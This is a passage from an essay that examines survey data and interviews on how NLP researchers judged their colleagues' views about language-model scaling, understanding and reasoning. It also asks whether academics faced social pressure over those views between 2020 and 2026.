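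This item is a poor measure of what respondents thought about reasoning, and no item in the survey was about whether models reason. It is about a possible model, so a respondent could agree with it and still think that GPT-3 understood nothing. It is also about understanding, and a person can hold that models reason without understanding, as *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* does. The team deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to use the word as they thought the community should. Many complained, but only 3–5% rejected any of the questions about understanding as ill-posed.

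Opinions differed widely between groups despite the even split overall. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. Men were more likely to agree than women, by 58% to 37%. The difference between universities and companies seems to have been smaller, since none of the ten strongest links that Michael and colleagues found between demographic traits and opinions connects job sector with answers to this question. Job sector did predict whether respondents thought private firms had too much influence, with 82% of academics and 58% of industry respondents agreeing.

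The overrepresentation of Americans affects the 51% agreement figure. If Americans had made up 35% of respondents instead of 58%, and agreement within each part of the sample had stayed the same, about 45% of respondents would have agreed. This correction is crude because ACL membership is only a proxy for the target group, but it suggests that the close match with the 49% prediction was partly luck.

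People who agreed that a text-only model could understand language were also more likely to see recent progress as a step towards AGI and to believe in scaling. Michael and colleagues describe "LM optimist" and "LM pessimist" positions (LM stands for language model), but warn that individuals don't divide neatly into two camps. The totals support this warning. Even if everyone who accepted the strong claim about scaling also accepted the claim about understanding, about two thirds of those who accepted the claim about understanding must have rejected the one about scaling, so a colleague who assumed they accepted both would usually have been wrong.

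### Could they have been guessing?

People who don't know what their colleagues think tend to guess somewhere in the middle. If enough of them do so, the average prediction moves towards 50% whatever the true figure is. Michael and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and it deserves to be taken seriously because nearly all the errors in the table are towards 50%.

For scaling, though, the amount of guessing would have to be enormous. Suppose a share *g* of respondents choose a band at random, so that their predictions average 50%, and all the others know the answer and choose the correct band, 0–20%, which counts as 10%. The average prediction is then

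50*g* + 10(1 − *g*) = 10 + 40*g*.

For this to equal 47, *g* must be 37/40, or about 93%. If the informed respondents knew less and chose 20–40%, *g* would still be 85%.

By comparison, 88% agreed with the benchmark item, so the correct band counts as 90%, and the same reasoning makes the average prediction 90 − 40*g*. For that to match the actual average of 65%, about 63% of people would have to be guessing. That is also a lot, but much less than the 93% for the scaling item, and the same people answered both questions. It would be odd if they knew so much less about their colleagues' views on scaling, which was not an obscure topic in 2022.

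Respondents' confidence in their predictions is weak evidence for the same conclusion. About 26% said they were slightly or not at all confident. If those people had guessed and everyone else had known the answer, the average for scaling would have been about 20%. But confidence was a bad guide to accuracy. The 5% who called themselves completely confident made the largest errors on average, although the differences between the groups were small.

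Guessing also fails to explain why researchers underestimated support for the three alternatives to scaling. When half the field holds a view, random guesses average 50%, which is accurate. The predictions for linguistic structure and expert-designed biases were at least 12 points below the actual figures of 50% and 51%. The third view, that linguistics or cognitive science would influence a leading system, was held by 61%. Guessing could have lowered the average prediction to 50% at most, an error of 11 points, and the actual error was at least 12. That one-point difference is too small to rely on, but the other two items are enough to rule out guessing as the explanation.

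A better rival explanation is that the predictions were right but the sample was unrepresentative. Respondents predicted the opinions of everyone in the target group, whereas the 17% describes only the 327 who replied. If 47% of the whole group believed in scaling, opponents must have been 4.3 times as likely as supporters to fill in the questionnaire. Nothing in the way the team recruited people suggests a difference that large, but a smaller one could easily have exaggerated the gap between the predictions and the survey result.

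The wording may also have exaggerated the gap between researchers' own views and those they predicted for their colleagues. "Practically any important problem" is a very strong claim. A researcher who was enthusiastic about scaling might have read it literally and disagreed when answering for herself, but read it as a test of who was for or against scaling when predicting her colleagues' answers. Michael and colleagues suggest that some answers reflect this kind of "signaling behavior". They argue that it should affect predictions as much as answers, which is reasonable but not certain, because people may read a statement more carefully when they have to commit to it.

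None of this makes a 30-point error disappear. The survey is good evidence that NLP researchers overestimated their colleagues' faith in scaling.

### Why a misjudged consensus does not prove pressure

This looks like a case of pluralistic ignorance, but it doesn't show that opponents of scaling had been afraid to speak, because the survey included no question about that.

The error could have arisen because supporters of scaling spoke up more often than opponents. If researchers judged by counting the opinions they heard, supporters would have needed to be 4.3 times as likely to speak as opponents for a 17% minority to look like 47%. But supporters might have spoken more because they had more to announce. In 2022 companies were publishing papers on ever larger models, with striking examples, and these papers got a great deal of attention. An academic who thought that linguistic structure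 would one day prove necessary had nothing comparable to show.

Michael and colleagues come closest to addressing whether researchers keep quiet about their views when they discuss the statement that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value. Two thirds of respondents agreed, but respondents' prediction of that share was 19 points too low. The team suggests that critics may be less likely to voice their views in public, or that they do speak but others think them unrepresentative. Only the first explanation involves silence, and critics may keep quiet about their field's low standards out of politeness or boredom rather than fear. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is correct.

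Other errors in respondents' estimates suggest that a view can be underestimated without being suppressed. About 89% of respondents thought that NLP research had been good for the world on balance, but they underestimated their colleagues' agreement by more than 15 points. Michael and colleagues infer that pessimistic voices may be too prominent in public discussion. NLP researchers probably felt little pressure to hide their approval of their own field, so doubts about scaling could also seem less common than they are without any such pressure.

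The predictions may also show whose views most influenced what researchers think their field believes. On linguistic structure, 65% of women and 42% of men agreed, and the predictions for this group of questions were closer to the men's answers. Men made up two thirds of the sample, so this may simply reflect their majority, or people may have heard women less or given their opinions less weight. Here too, social pressure is a possible explanation but not a necessary one.

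The understanding item gives even less support to the idea of hidden opinion, because respondents on average predicted the field's split correctly. Neither sceptics nor proponents could reasonably claim that most of their colleagues secretly agreed with them. But the objection about guessing applies here too. If every respondent had chosen a band at random, the average prediction would have been 50% and would have looked perfectly accurate. So although the result shows no misjudgement, it does not show that researchers knew what their colleagues thought.

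Researchers could also have an accurate picture of the whole field and still face pressure in one part of it. About three in ten Europeans thought that a text-only model could understand language, and about four in ten Americans denied it. Researchers in either minority might have correctly felt outnumbered in their own departments. The meta-questions covered the entire target group, so they can't show how well people knew the opinions of those who would review their papers or decide on their promotion. Researchers' recollections of these years are a better source for that.

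### What later surveys asked

Language models have improved greatly since 2022, and several organisations have surveyed experts about AI in that time. The results of these surveys should be compared with care. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field, and that similar questions produce substantially different answers when worded differently.

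Doubts about scaling were still common in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report by a panel of 24 researchers, together with a survey of 475 people (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI (*Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). According to The Decoder, 67% of the respondents worked in universities and 53% in North America.

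This result can't be compared directly with the 83% who rejected the scaling claim in 2022 to judge how much opinion had moved, because the AAAI question was about AGI rather than solving problems in NLP, and AAAI's respondents came from the whole of AI. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer. Only 36% answered the questions on *AI Perception vs. Reality*, for example, so some of the survey's percentages describe far fewer than 475 people. The survey records what mostly academic researchers believed by early 2025, before a general-purpose model solved the unit distance problem in 2026, and their views may have changed since.

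A researcher who doubted in 2025 that scaling would lead to AGI could point to a survey, published by one of the field's main associations, in which a majority shared her doubt. This is evidence against the complaint that such researchers were isolated. She might still have been isolated if she worked at a company, since only 19% of the respondents did.

One question in another survey suggests how much the answer depends on which experts are asked. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 27% of AI experts agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 3.57, while academics and engineers each averaged no more than 2.4. Someone who doubts that existing methods can produce AGI could therefore be in the majority among engineers but in the minority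 among safety researchers.

The gaps between men and women and between universities and companies also reappeared in a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts. Among the men, 63% expected AI to affect the United States positively over the next two decades, compared with 36% of the women. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Pew did not ask these experts about machine understanding, so the results are not direct evidence about the earlier split on that question. They do make it less likely that the 2022 differences were only due to who found the questionnaire on Twitter.

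None of these results shows whether researchers still misjudge their colleagues' views. The 2022 error about scaling may have disappeared after researchers had argued about ChatGPT for a few years, or it may have grown.

The Forecasting Research Institute comes closest to asking experts what they think their colleagues believe. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which started in June 2025, regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and others, along with "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts in the first three rounds, so readers can examine their reasons as well as their numbers.

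In a round from April and May 2026, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a very good (90th-percentile) professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert put the probability at 80%. Assuming such agreement happens, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

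The question behind these dates concerns other people's opinions as well as machines, though many readers will take the answers as forecasts about machines alone. An expert who expected AGI in 2035, but thought her colleagues would take five years to admit it had arrived, should have answered 2040. If she thought they would announce it too early, she should have given a date before 2035. The answers don't separate what experts expect of AGI from what they expect of their colleagues.

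An earlier question in the same panel caused a public argument for this reason. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one in December 2030. The essay *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) correctly objected to treating these answers as the probability of each scenario, since someone might be certain that progress will be slow and still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute changed the wording of its report.

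These questions are also awkward as meta-questions because they ask what colleagues will think years from now, so a wrong prediction may come from misjudging AI rather than colleagues. The metasurvey compared people's predictions with answers given at the same time, which is why its 30-point error is so informative. The institute could do the same by asking panellists what share of the panel believes something today.

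The panel is more useful for detecting sudden changes. If many experts had been hiding their real views and then stopped, their ratings might have jumped. The institute asked panellists in 2025 and again in 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. This small rise looks like people revising their opinions as evidence came in. But it is only weak evidence against hidden opinion, because the question asks about impact rather than whether models reason, and people who hide their views from colleagues may still share them in a survey.

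Anthropic compared its own staff's expectations of AI with the public's. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff and 5% of American workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, according to the Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), which gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff from all departments and 10,980 adults.

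The 91% figure among Anthropic staff might reflect pressure to conform, since they were answering their employer's internal poll about the technology it sells. It could also be high because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join Anthropic, and those who work there see AI perform well every day. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff said that a task takes them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of US adults. Sacher and colleagues also found that staff and the public drew much the same connection between AI doing more of their own work and higher unemployment. This fits the idea that the two groups differ mainly in what they expect AI to be able to do.

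Comparing a company's staff with the general public can't show how much each cause contributes. Academic AI researchers would have been a better control group, since they share much of the staff's expertise but not their employer. The response options also differed slightly. US adults could answer "don't know", which 12–21% did depending on the question, and the analysis dropped those answers. Staff could skip a question but couldn't answer "don't know".

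For its comparison, Anthropic also did not ask staff to guess what their colleagues would say. If staff had predicted 99% agreement about a Nobel-level discovery when the real figure was 91%, that would have suggested the company's doubters were less visible than they should have been.

None of these later surveys appears to include a question about whether AI researchers keep their views on machine reasoning to themselves. The survey of psychology professors by Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues shows that researchers will answer such questions about far more sensitive subjects. In an equivalent survey for AI, researchers would say whether current models reason, under a stated definition, and estimate what share of their department and of the whole field would agree. They would also report whether they had ever held back their view in a talk, paper or meeting, and what they had expected to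 happen if they expressed it.

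## Did language researchers have to take sides between 2020 and 2023?

The metasurvey recorded what NLP researchers believed in 2022, but not what it was like to express those beliefs among colleagues. Two sets of interviews provide some evidence about that.

In April 2025 Quanta Magazine published an oral history of natural language processing (NLP), based on interviews with 19 current and former researchers, including students, professors and company founders. The magazine named them, edited their words for length and clarity, and did not explain how it chose them. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers for about an hour each and quoted them anonymously. They looked for variety in career stage, employer and research area, and asked participants to recommend others. Of the people they approached, 82% agreed to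 take part. About two thirds of the participants worked in universities, and nearly all worked in the United States. All had published at least three papers, so the study misses people who left the field early, some of whom may have had the worst experiences.

Interviews like these can show that somebody felt a pressure and how it worked, but not how many others felt it, and interviewees can misremember. Quanta's interviewees were describing arguments up to five years old, and they knew how the models had turned out. Gururaja and colleagues did their interviews between November 2022 and May 2023, so their participants had less hindsight. But the prepared questions were about methods, funding, software and the direction of the field, not penalties for holding a view, so we can infer little if a participant didn't mention penalties.

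### The octopus

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, spent the late 2010s arguing on Twitter with people who thought language models understood language. Many were thinking of BERT, a model Google released in 2018. Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, suggested turning the argument into a peer-reviewed paper to settle it. Bender told Quanta Magazine that the paper "did not put an end to it."

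In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. The relation is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, or what a speaker wants to get across by using it. They define understanding as recovering *i* from *e*. A model that learns only by predicting text is trained on many examples of *e* but none of *i*, so they conclude that it has no way to learn how the two are related.

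They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He has never seen the islands and knows no English, but he is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. One day he cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

While A chats about her day, the octopus does well because his replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building it. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so he repeats something B used to say in reply to similar-sounding messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear chases A, who has a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, and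 the bear eats her before she can discover the deception. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

In their view, listening for longer would not help the octopus, because people keep saying new things about a changing world. They make the same point with computer code. A model trained on every Java program on a public website, but never shown one running, should be unable to predict a program's output.

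This is an argument about understanding, and a model might lack understanding in this sense and still reason. But Bender and Koller also discuss reasoning, and describe the apparent ability to "reason" as "sometimes a mirage". They cite an experiment in which BERT scored well on a test of argument comprehension, then fell to chance after researchers added versions of the questions with one part negated, so that telltale words no longer gave away the answer. The experiment is good evidence about BERT, but not about later models.

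Bender and Koller also limit their argument to systems that learn only from text, exempting those that learn from additional sources such as photographs paired with descriptions. Many current models learn from images and from human ratings of their answers, so the argument does not apply to them directly.

### A long reply

Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington and later the lead author of the metasurvey, answered in a paper-length blog post, *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020). Michael points out that the octopus only ever has to produce text. If the test of understanding is whether the octopus's messages look like B's, it isn't obvious why the octopus couldn't learn to pass it from text.

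Michael's best argument is that the octopus would need little contact with the world to learn what words mean. Suppose it has learned from the messages where every colour word lies between light and dark, warm and cool, and saturated and washed out, without knowing what any of these words refer to. It swims to the surface, and A shows it examples of light, dark, warm, cool, saturated and washed-out colours. The octopus can now pick out lavender, although nobody has ever shown it that colour. Michael asks when it learned what "lavender" means, and the only answer he can accept is "partly underwater, and partly on land".

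Michael applies the same idea to the code example. Programmers write tests that state what a program should output. If a file contains a function that doubles numbers and a test that begins "the double of 4 equals", the next item is 8. A model that predicts such items well is in effect running the function. Bender and Koller had anticipated this argument and replied that a system able to recognise tests has already had some help from outside the text. Michael thinks this help could be as slight as a tendency to notice useful patterns, which any learning system must have.

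Michael also thinks it is unfair to judge a model's knowledge by the text it produces. When another researcher had BERT complete "A robin is not a ...", its top guesses were "robin" and "bird". These answers could reflect ignorance, but the model's task was to guess which words people write, and people often write things that are unusual or untrue.

These objections narrow the claim that made Bender and Koller's paper famous. Given their definition of meaning, it is close to a truism that text alone does not contain it. The octopus thought experiment can't show how much a model can learn from text plus a small amount of contact with the world, which is an empirical question. One of their predictions also failed within months. They had argued that no model trained purely on text could do simple arithmetic, but the blogger Gwern Branwen found that GPT-3, released in June 2020, answered their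 arithmetic questions correctly.

Michael nevertheless agreed with much of the paper. He thought that saying models "understand language" relies on unstated and unjustified assumptions about beliefs and truth, and that researchers should look more closely at how a model gets its answers.

The exchange is also evidence of how people in the two camps treated each other. Sam Bowman, who then taught at New York University and now works at Anthropic, told Quanta that the octopus argument was "quite divisive". Yet the field's main conference gave the paper an award, and in it Bender and Koller thank Bowman for discussions, "without implying any agreement". Michael was a student criticizing the work of Bender, a senior linguist at his own university. She read a draft of his post and corrected some of his misunderstandings, and he thanked her in print. In a 2025 interview he called the post a "takedown"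 and said that, between the lines, "I am eviscerating", but the post is much gentler than those remarks suggest.

### For and against the parrots

The next paper caused more trouble, and a dispute over it ended in Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, where she worked on AI ethics. Gebru had asked Bender whether she knew of any work on the risks of ever larger models, and the two then wrote the paper with colleagues.

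*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) makes four arguments about large language models. Training them uses a great deal of energy, with an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in one unusually energy-intensive procedure, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The models learn from more internet text than anyone can document, and that text overrepresents the views of the privileged, including racist and sexist ones. Research on beating benchmarks with these models takes time away from other approaches to language understanding. Finally, people read intention into any fluent text, so they may trust or be hurt by text that nobody meant. The title refers to this last problem, since a "stochastic parrot" is a system that stitches together word sequences according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". The paper recommends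 that researchers consider environmental impact first and collect only as much data as they can document.

A researcher could easily accept some of these arguments and reject others. Energy use does not depend on whether a model understands anything, and a model that reasons perfectly could still repeat prejudices. But Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India told Quanta Magazine that, although Bender had raised things worth thinking about, she disliked how "the entire NLP community kind of organized themselves for and against the paper". The later forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* blames this split on the phrase "stochastic parrots", arguing that it stands for so many claims that critics of language models can keep using it after someone has refuted one of them.

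Goldberg's (2021) opinion of the Stochastic Parrots paper didn't fit neatly into "for" or "against". In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, he endorsed most of its content and said people should read it. But he objected that the dangers it describes apply to small models as well as large ones, so the question in its subtitle, whether models can be too big, was the wrong one. He also thought it presented a political view as though there were no alternative. His example was that a model that has never seen a slur can't help anyone detect abuse. Some readers answered that he was attacking recommendations the paper doesn't make. One argued that size matters because larger models are harder to interpret, and added that Goldberg could have made his points with "a little more grace". Goldberg added clarifications the next day and linked to his critics.

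That exchange was blunt but mostly about the arguments. Lissack (2021) was more personal in *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots*, where he found the ethics of the Stochastic Parrots paper "lacking" and asked scientists not to follow Gebru and Bender.

The dispute was unpleasant to watch for people who respected both sides. Bali left Twitter because the arguments stressed her. Julie Kallini, then an undergraduate at Princeton, noticed that her research adviser was on one side and professors she admired elsewhere were on the other. "I didn't know what side to be on," she said. R. Thomas McCoy, now a linguist at Yale, remembered that the question of whether someone was pro- or anti-LLM (large language model) was "in the water".

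Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, said that anyone who wanted to do lasting research had to "take a side". His reason was partly intellectual, since the choice affects how a researcher approaches almost any problem. Someone who expects larger models to solve translation, for example, will not spend five years writing grammar rules for it. Students have to make this choice even when they face no social pressure.

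So the students who felt they had to choose may have been responding to both a real decision about what to work on and a fear of disappointing someone. In those Quanta quotes, no one describes a threat, a bad reference or a lost place. Kallini went on to a doctorate at Stanford. But students depend on their advisers for references and jobs, so it would be natural for them to worry about a disagreement without being told to.

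### "API science"

The clearest rule about respectable research concerned GPT-3. OpenAI did not release the model, so outsiders could use it only through an API, which let them send text to the company's computers and get text back, and they eventually had to pay. Bowman recalled that for a while it was "really frowned upon" to publish studies primarily about GPT-3. According to Michael, some people dismissed such work as "API science", while others replied that researchers needed to study the best systems available. Anna Rogers, a computer scientist in Copenhagen, lost interest in building another benchmark because testing GPT-3 seemed to her like "product testing for free".

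There was a good scientific reason for this attitude. An experiment is worth more if somebody else can repeat it, and OpenAI could change or withdraw its models at any time. It kept fixed versions of its newer models for only three months, according to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. Peer review could easily take longer. Outsiders also couldn't check whether a model had seen the test questions during training. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) notes that such exposure had produced illusory gains on tasks from coding to puzzles about what other people believe. Some impressive results for closed models were therefore probably wrong, and a field that distrusted them would have avoided some overclaiming.

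Most participants in the study by Gururaja and colleagues doubted the scientific value of experiments on models they could not inspect. One called the search for better prompts (the instructions users give a model) a pseudoscience of "just poking at the model". Someone who worked on language models at a company disagreed and compared the models to the particle collider at CERN, which physicists use even though there is only one. Gururaja and colleagues point out that the collider is a public project, unlike most large language models.

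Researchers can distrust closed models without taking a view on whether they reason. They would then discount a paper in which GPT-3 solves a puzzle as much as one in which it fails. But GPT-3 was much more capable than the models that academics could freely inspect, so in practice this distrust weighed more against evidence of strong performance. Suppose a group finds that an open model solves 20% of a set of logic problems and GPT-3 solves 60%. If only the first result is considered respectable, the literature will understate what the best models can do, even though no reviewer has penalised anyone for thinking that models reason.

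Some academics did see the stronger results for themselves. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, tried to expose GPT-3 as a party trick by asking it logic questions. He failed, and admitted to his group that it was "definitely much more than a party trick". Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on the tasks from his recent doctoral students' dissertations and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Both had early access, Potts through a member of his group. Dugan compared the experience to having a secret, since he could amaze people just by bringing them to his laptop. Knowledge that spreads this way reaches well-connected people first. Companies, meanwhile, could publish papers about their own models without needing anyone's permission to use them.

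Bowman thought the two groups had drifted apart partly because they rarely talked. Academics saw the people scaling up models in industry as outsiders. Dugan's memory of the 2022 metasurvey fits this. When he read its statements about scaling and AGI, he thought the people who believed them sounded like "nutcases". He attached a stigma to the view, though privately, and the survey's results showed that few of his colleagues held the strong view about scaling. Many participants in Gururaja and colleagues' study likewise talked about other people valuing scale, but few placed much value on it themselves as a research contribution.

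It is unclear how much the low status of GPT-3 work reflected hostility to what the model could do. Gururaja and colleagues found that most participants gave low status to any project that applies a known method to one more task, including work with BERT that nobody had to pay for. Those who thought that scaling was difficult and produced surprises tended to respect it more. This looks like ordinary snobbery about easy work. Neither set of interviews compares how reviewers treated equally good papers about GPT-3's failures and successes, and nobody in the oral history names a paper that reviewers rejected for showing what GPT-3 could do.

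### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A week later, at one of the field's leading conferences, Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI heard someone ask whether this would be the last NLP conference. Beltagy told Quanta Magazine that many of the problems researchers had been working on disappeared in a day. McCoy said that a rival often makes a single project pointless, but ChatGPT did this to whole types of research.

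Doctoral students had the most to lose, and some formed support groups. Dugan knew of nobody who quit, but he saw "quiet quitting" among students whose dissertation topics had been reduced to applying a model. One of Ray Mooney's students at the University of Texas considered dropping out, suspecting that the important work was now happening in companies, and Mooney thought the student might be right.

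At Hugging Face, a company known for sharing open AI software, the pressure came from management. Nazneen Rajani recalled that her manager, Thomas Wolf, called her a few days after she had given a keynote at that conference. He told her that the company had fired people from the research team, and that those who remained would either build large models or train them to follow instructions. He recommended that she pick one if she wanted to stay. Until then, she said, researchers there had mostly worked on whatever they liked. This is her account alone, but it is specific and comes from someone who benefited from the change. Her later work on reproducing ChatGPT openly helped her raise money for her own company.

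Rajani was choosing a research subject, and she could have made the same choice while believing that language models understand nothing. The students' loss was even less of a penalty for their views. If a general model does in seconds what a dissertation was meant to achieve, the dissertation loses value whichever side its author takes.

A technical shock alone can cause this kind of despair, as it did in 2005, when nobody was arguing about machine reasoning. Saphra and colleagues describe a talk that year in which Franz Och of Google showed translation quality rising steadily as his system trained on more text, far beyond what anyone else had achieved. One of these researchers, who attended the talk, recalls professors panicking about their grant applications and students despairing of their dissertations. Large commercial systems led the rankings for translation into English for years afterwards,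 until an academic group with modest hardware won in 2013.

The idea of a respectable project did change quickly. At the same conference in December 2023, Dugan saw "just prompting and evaluation of language models". About three years earlier, researchers had needed an excuse to study a closed model, but now they increasingly had to justify leaving closed models out of their comparisons. A participant in the study by Gururaja and colleagues said that everybody used to know Google's system was better, but nobody had to match its accuracy, and now they did. Rogers objected in an essay. Willison (2023), in *3rd April 2023*, quotes her proposed rule that a system which "is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline", meaning a comparison that authors must include. ACL Rolling Review, the field's shared reviewing system, now advises reviewers not to demand comparisons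 with closed models.

People who wanted to avoid neural networks altogether had felt pressure for longer. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the ACL's archive cited BERT. One senior researcher told Gururaja and colleagues that anyone who tries to break the paradigm is "gonna get bad reviews, and that's fatal these days". Another participant knew linguists who had left NLP because the focus on machine learning alienated them. These are the most direct complaints of career harm in either set of interviews, and both concern methods. But sceptics were probably more likely to want other methods, so they would have borne most of any penalty for using them. Only a minority of participants complained of such a penalty, and they more often blamed poor reviews on the field's growth, which had left much of the reviewing to inexperienced people.

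### Moving between the camps

Several people in Quanta Magazine's oral history seem to have changed their minds, or kept unfashionable views, without hurting their careers. Potts told his group he had been wrong about GPT-3 and is now chair of linguistics at Stanford. Mooney still says the type of neural network behind these models is conceptually the wrong one for language, while granting that it does amazing things. Bender calls the turn to chatbots "a dead end", and she was president of the ACL in 2024. Rogers is editor-in-chief of ACL Rolling Review and says she isn't concerned about the field's future, because she doesn't think it has solved language.

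A magazine looking for good speakers would tend to find successful people like these, but their careers still show that not everyone who held the wrong opinion lost standing. Ellie Pavlick, whom Bender and Koller thanked alongside Bowman, works at both Brown University and Google DeepMind and thinks that understanding language now requires explaining what the models are doing. Kallini, who once couldn't tell which side to be on, says that she and plenty of others work across NLP, computational linguistics and AI.

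Bali thinks researchers in much of the Global South never cared as much about the philosophical quarrel and wanted to know how to make the technology work where they lived. After ChatGPT came out, many people in India planned to let models work in English and translate the results. Bali saw that a maths question about sharing a key lime pie would puzzle most Indian children even in perfect Hindi, because they don't know what a key lime pie is. She began working on that problem instead.

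## Do academics pay a price for saying that models reason?

Since ChatGPT came out, many people who follow AI closely have complained that scholars in linguistics, the humanities, the social sciences and AI ethics have made it disreputable to say that language models reason. They say that colleagues treat anyone who does so as a dupe or a salesman.

There seem to be no documented cases in which a university dismissed a scholar, or a journal rejected her paper, because she thought that models reason. Such cases would be the strongest evidence that academics are penalized for this view. Their absence is only weak evidence against it, since hiring committees that reject a candidate for a bad reason rarely write it down.

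Some academics report facing hostility. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes about AI, said in May 2025 that he would post less on the social network Bluesky because talking about AI there was "just really fraught". According to Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, a left-wing journalist replied, "Maybe we can chase him off the goddamn earth too." Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a Cambridge research programme on the future of AI, told the magazine that people regularly call him a useful idiot for Big Tech.

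Neither Mollick nor Ó hÉigeartaigh reports losing a job, a grant or a publication. Mollick's antagonist was a journalist, and the insult to Ó hÉigeartaigh is about whose side he is on rather than whether models reason. But Mollick cut back on what he posted. A hostile audience can reduce one side's presence in a public debate this way, even if no institution takes part.

### The charge of denial

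The rest of the case against universities is mostly commentary. The journalist Kelsey Piper accused academics of denial in 2025, and two more writers did the same in early 2026.

Dan Kagan-Kans's Transformer essay criticizes the political left, but he traces the left's view of AI to academics, especially Emily Bender. Left-wing magazines often say that models "just" or "simply" predict the next word. Kagan-Kans compares this to the argument that carbon dioxide can't warm the planet because it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. Both arguments describe the mechanism in a way that makes it sound minor, instead of measuring its effect.

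Kagan-Kans also points to the words "in principle" in Bender's claim that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. Because of those words, no improvement in performance could count against the claim. He concludes that it is philosophical, and that people who repeat it third-hand wrongly believe they are reporting what models can do. He is right about her argument, and he gives a good account of how doubts about whether models understand lead people to understate how well they perform. But repeating a philosophical argument carelessly is only a mistake, and it doesn't punish anyone for saying that models reason.

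As evidence, Kagan-Kans quotes descriptions of models as glorified autocomplete from The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1. He chose the quotations himself, and he grants that other left-leaning outlets, such as The New Yorker, are more open-minded. He also cites a survey in which 44% of Republican political consultants used AI daily for work, against 28% of Democratic ones. Neither the quotations nor the survey measures opinion in universities. For that he relies on Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that the researchers most optimistic about rapid progress have disproportionately gone to companies, partly for the computing power. If so, academics as a group would seem sceptical even if every department welcomed optimists.

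Alexander Kustov of the University of Notre Dame argued in *Academics Need to Wake Up on AI* (2026) that AI can already do most social science research tasks better than the world's average professor. He accused his fellow academics of an absurd double standard, because they fault AI while tolerating a system that routinely produces results nobody can replicate.

It would be a real sign of social pressure if papers that credit models with reasoning were judged more harshly than equally good papers that don't, but Kustov compares the treatment of AI with the treatment of human researchers. He also explains much of the disagreement without social pressure. *Academics Need to Wake Up on AI, Part II* describes a "jagged frontier", meaning that a model can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks no harder. Critics cite the tasks that models do badly, and enthusiasts cite the ones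 they do well. Journals are also slow, so a critique of GPT-4 may appear long after better models have. Academics who rely on such papers will underrate current models even if nobody pressures them to.

The Infinitesimal's *Thoughts on AI in academia* describes a small test of the claim about the average professor. Its author, a statistical geneticist, gave two AI agents the same nine projects, all suitable for a new doctoral student. The agents took about 15 minutes per project and cost about $60 in total. The geneticist would have been impressed to get any of the 18 results from a student after a month or two of full-time work, and two of the results used effective approaches that the geneticist had not thought of. The geneticist says in the same post that AGI has not arrived.

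This is one expert's grading, the expert knew that machines had produced the work, and genetics isn't one of the accused disciplines. But a taboo on praising models would have discouraged such a post, and the geneticist apologized in it only for criticizing them. Before complaining that the solutions weren't creative, the geneticist admitted that this "will surely sound like coping".

### What the accused replied

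Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, answered Kagan-Kans in an essay called "Actually, the left is winning the AI debate". Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, calls the essay persuasive and says it argues that the left "actually owns this space right now". That answer is about politics, and the left could be winning the public argument over AI and still be wrong about what models can do.

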